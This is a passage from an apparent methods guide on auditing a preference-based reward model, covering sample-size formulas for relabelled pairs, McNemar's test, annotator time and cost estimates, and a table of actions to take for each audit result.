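This gives about 2,050 pairs in each set. *evalci* (2026), a software library that does this kind of calculation, cites earlier research showing that standard language test sets are often too small to detect the differences that papers report.

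Relabelling the same pairs can take fewer, because a pair that is hard to judge is hard both times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that when two sets of results cover the same questions, the uncertainty in their difference shrinks as the results become more closely correlated. For relabelled pairs, the number needed depends on d, the share of labels that change, and δ, the change in accuracy:

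n = [1.96·√d + 0.84·√(d − δ²)]²/δ²

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*'s repeat test, 32% of preferences changed over three days. With d = 32% and δ = 4 points, the developer needs about 1,570 pairs. If only 20% of labels changed, about 980 would be enough. If old and new labels matched the reward model independently of each other, d would be 42%, and relabelling would take as many pairs as using separate samples.

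The developer won't know d in advance. One solution, borrowed from medical trials, is to relabel a few hundred pairs, count how many labels changed without looking at which way they changed, and use that count to set the final number of pairs to relabel. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* applies this idea to medical tests.

Suppose the developer relabels 1,600 pairs and 512 labels change. The reward model's choice matches the old label in 288 of those pairs and the new label in 224. The difference is 64 pairs, or 4% of the 1,600. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, compares those two counts and ignores the pairs whose labels stayed the same. Here the difference is 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the ordinary and mid-p versions of the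 test have more power than the exact version, which researchers often use for small samples.

Researchers disagree about whether to label more items or collect more labels per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results for the same budget. In this audit, accuracy is best measured on many different pairs, but estimating the ceiling requires several labels on the same pair. The developer can therefore label every pair once, then add four more labels to a random 400 pairs in each set.

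These formulas assume that pairs are independent. If many pairs share a prompt or an annotator, the real uncertainty is larger. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. Correlated errors between annotators also increase the real uncertainty.

Even with independent pairs, these samples can't establish every finding in the worked example. The 4-point change in labels has a margin of error of almost 3 points. The 2 points of reward-model error have a margin of roughly 4 points, so the true figure could easily be zero.

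### How many hours it takes

Published labelling times vary widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), annotators took 56–57 seconds per judgement, not counting long pauses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds. (Some image questions in *MM-RLHF* (2025) took over eight minutes.)

| Part of the audit | Labels | Hours at 57 seconds | Hours at 419 seconds |
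|---|---|---|---|
| Old pairs, relabelled once | 1,600 | 25 | 186 |
| New pairs, labelled once | 1,070 | 17 | 125 |
| Four more labels on 400 pairs in each set | 3,200 | 51 | 372 |
| Current policy against the previous one | 780 | 12 | 91 |
| Total | 6,650 | 105 | 774 |

Some labels will be unusable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete responses, failed attention checks and similar problems. At that rate, the developer would need to collect about 7,900 labels, which would take 125 to 920 hours and cost around $44,000 at the Llama 2 estimate.

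Expert review takes additional time. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts spent about 242 hours on roughly 3,000 evaluations, or just under five minutes each. The suggested limit was 20 minutes per evaluation. At those rates, reviewing 600 responses would take about 50 to 200 hours. Checking facts against documents would probably take closer to 200.

The whole audit would take ten people working 30 hours a week between a few days and nearly four weeks. That is too slow for supervising a training run that lasts a day or two, so most of the audit belongs between runs. The 300 high-reward responses should come first, since ten experts could review them in a day or two.

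### What each result should trigger

The developer should decide before the audit how large a change would justify each action. Otherwise, the developer could easily dismiss an inconvenient result as too small to matter.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on the old pairs, and annotators interpret a criterion in different ways | Write new instructions and relabel the affected pairs |
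| Accuracy falls on the old pairs, but annotators understand the task and apply it carefully | Find out whether the workforce or people's views changed, then collect new labels if the new judgements are the ones the model should follow |
| Accuracy falls only on the new pairs, and the ceiling stays the same | Collect labels on the policy's current responses and retrain the reward model |
| Accuracy and the ceiling both fall on the new pairs | Check for near-duplicates, then decide whether one score can serve people who disagree |
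| Accuracy stays far below the ceiling after retraining on current labels | Try a different reward model |
| Serious faults are more common in high-reward responses, or people prefer the previous policy | Stop the run and return to an earlier checkpoint |

The developer can find out how annotators interpret the instructions by asking them to explain some of their choices, which is worth doing before ordering new labels. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, spoken explanations added about five minutes per judgement, so explaining 200 judgements would add around 16 hours.

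When accuracy falls only on the new pairs, the developer should also check which of them the reward model gets wrong. Cai and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and treating the cases it can't confidently place as common to both sets. If most of the errors are on pairs that resemble old ones, giving more weight to similar old labels may be enough, but if most are on unfamiliar pairs, the developer needs new labels. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that the related method it presents can't yet analyse text directly, so the developer would have to compare measurable features such as length, topic and format.

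In the worked example, the expert review found serious errors to be three times as common in the high-reward responses, so the developer should first stop the run, even though reward-model error explains only about 2 points of the fall in accuracy. The developer should then find out why labels on the old pairs changed, starting with the instructions and any signs of guessing. If the new judgements turn out to be sound, the developer should retrain the reward model on them, with expert labels for the factual errors. A different reward model is worth trying only if much of the 12-point gap on the old pairs remains after retraining.
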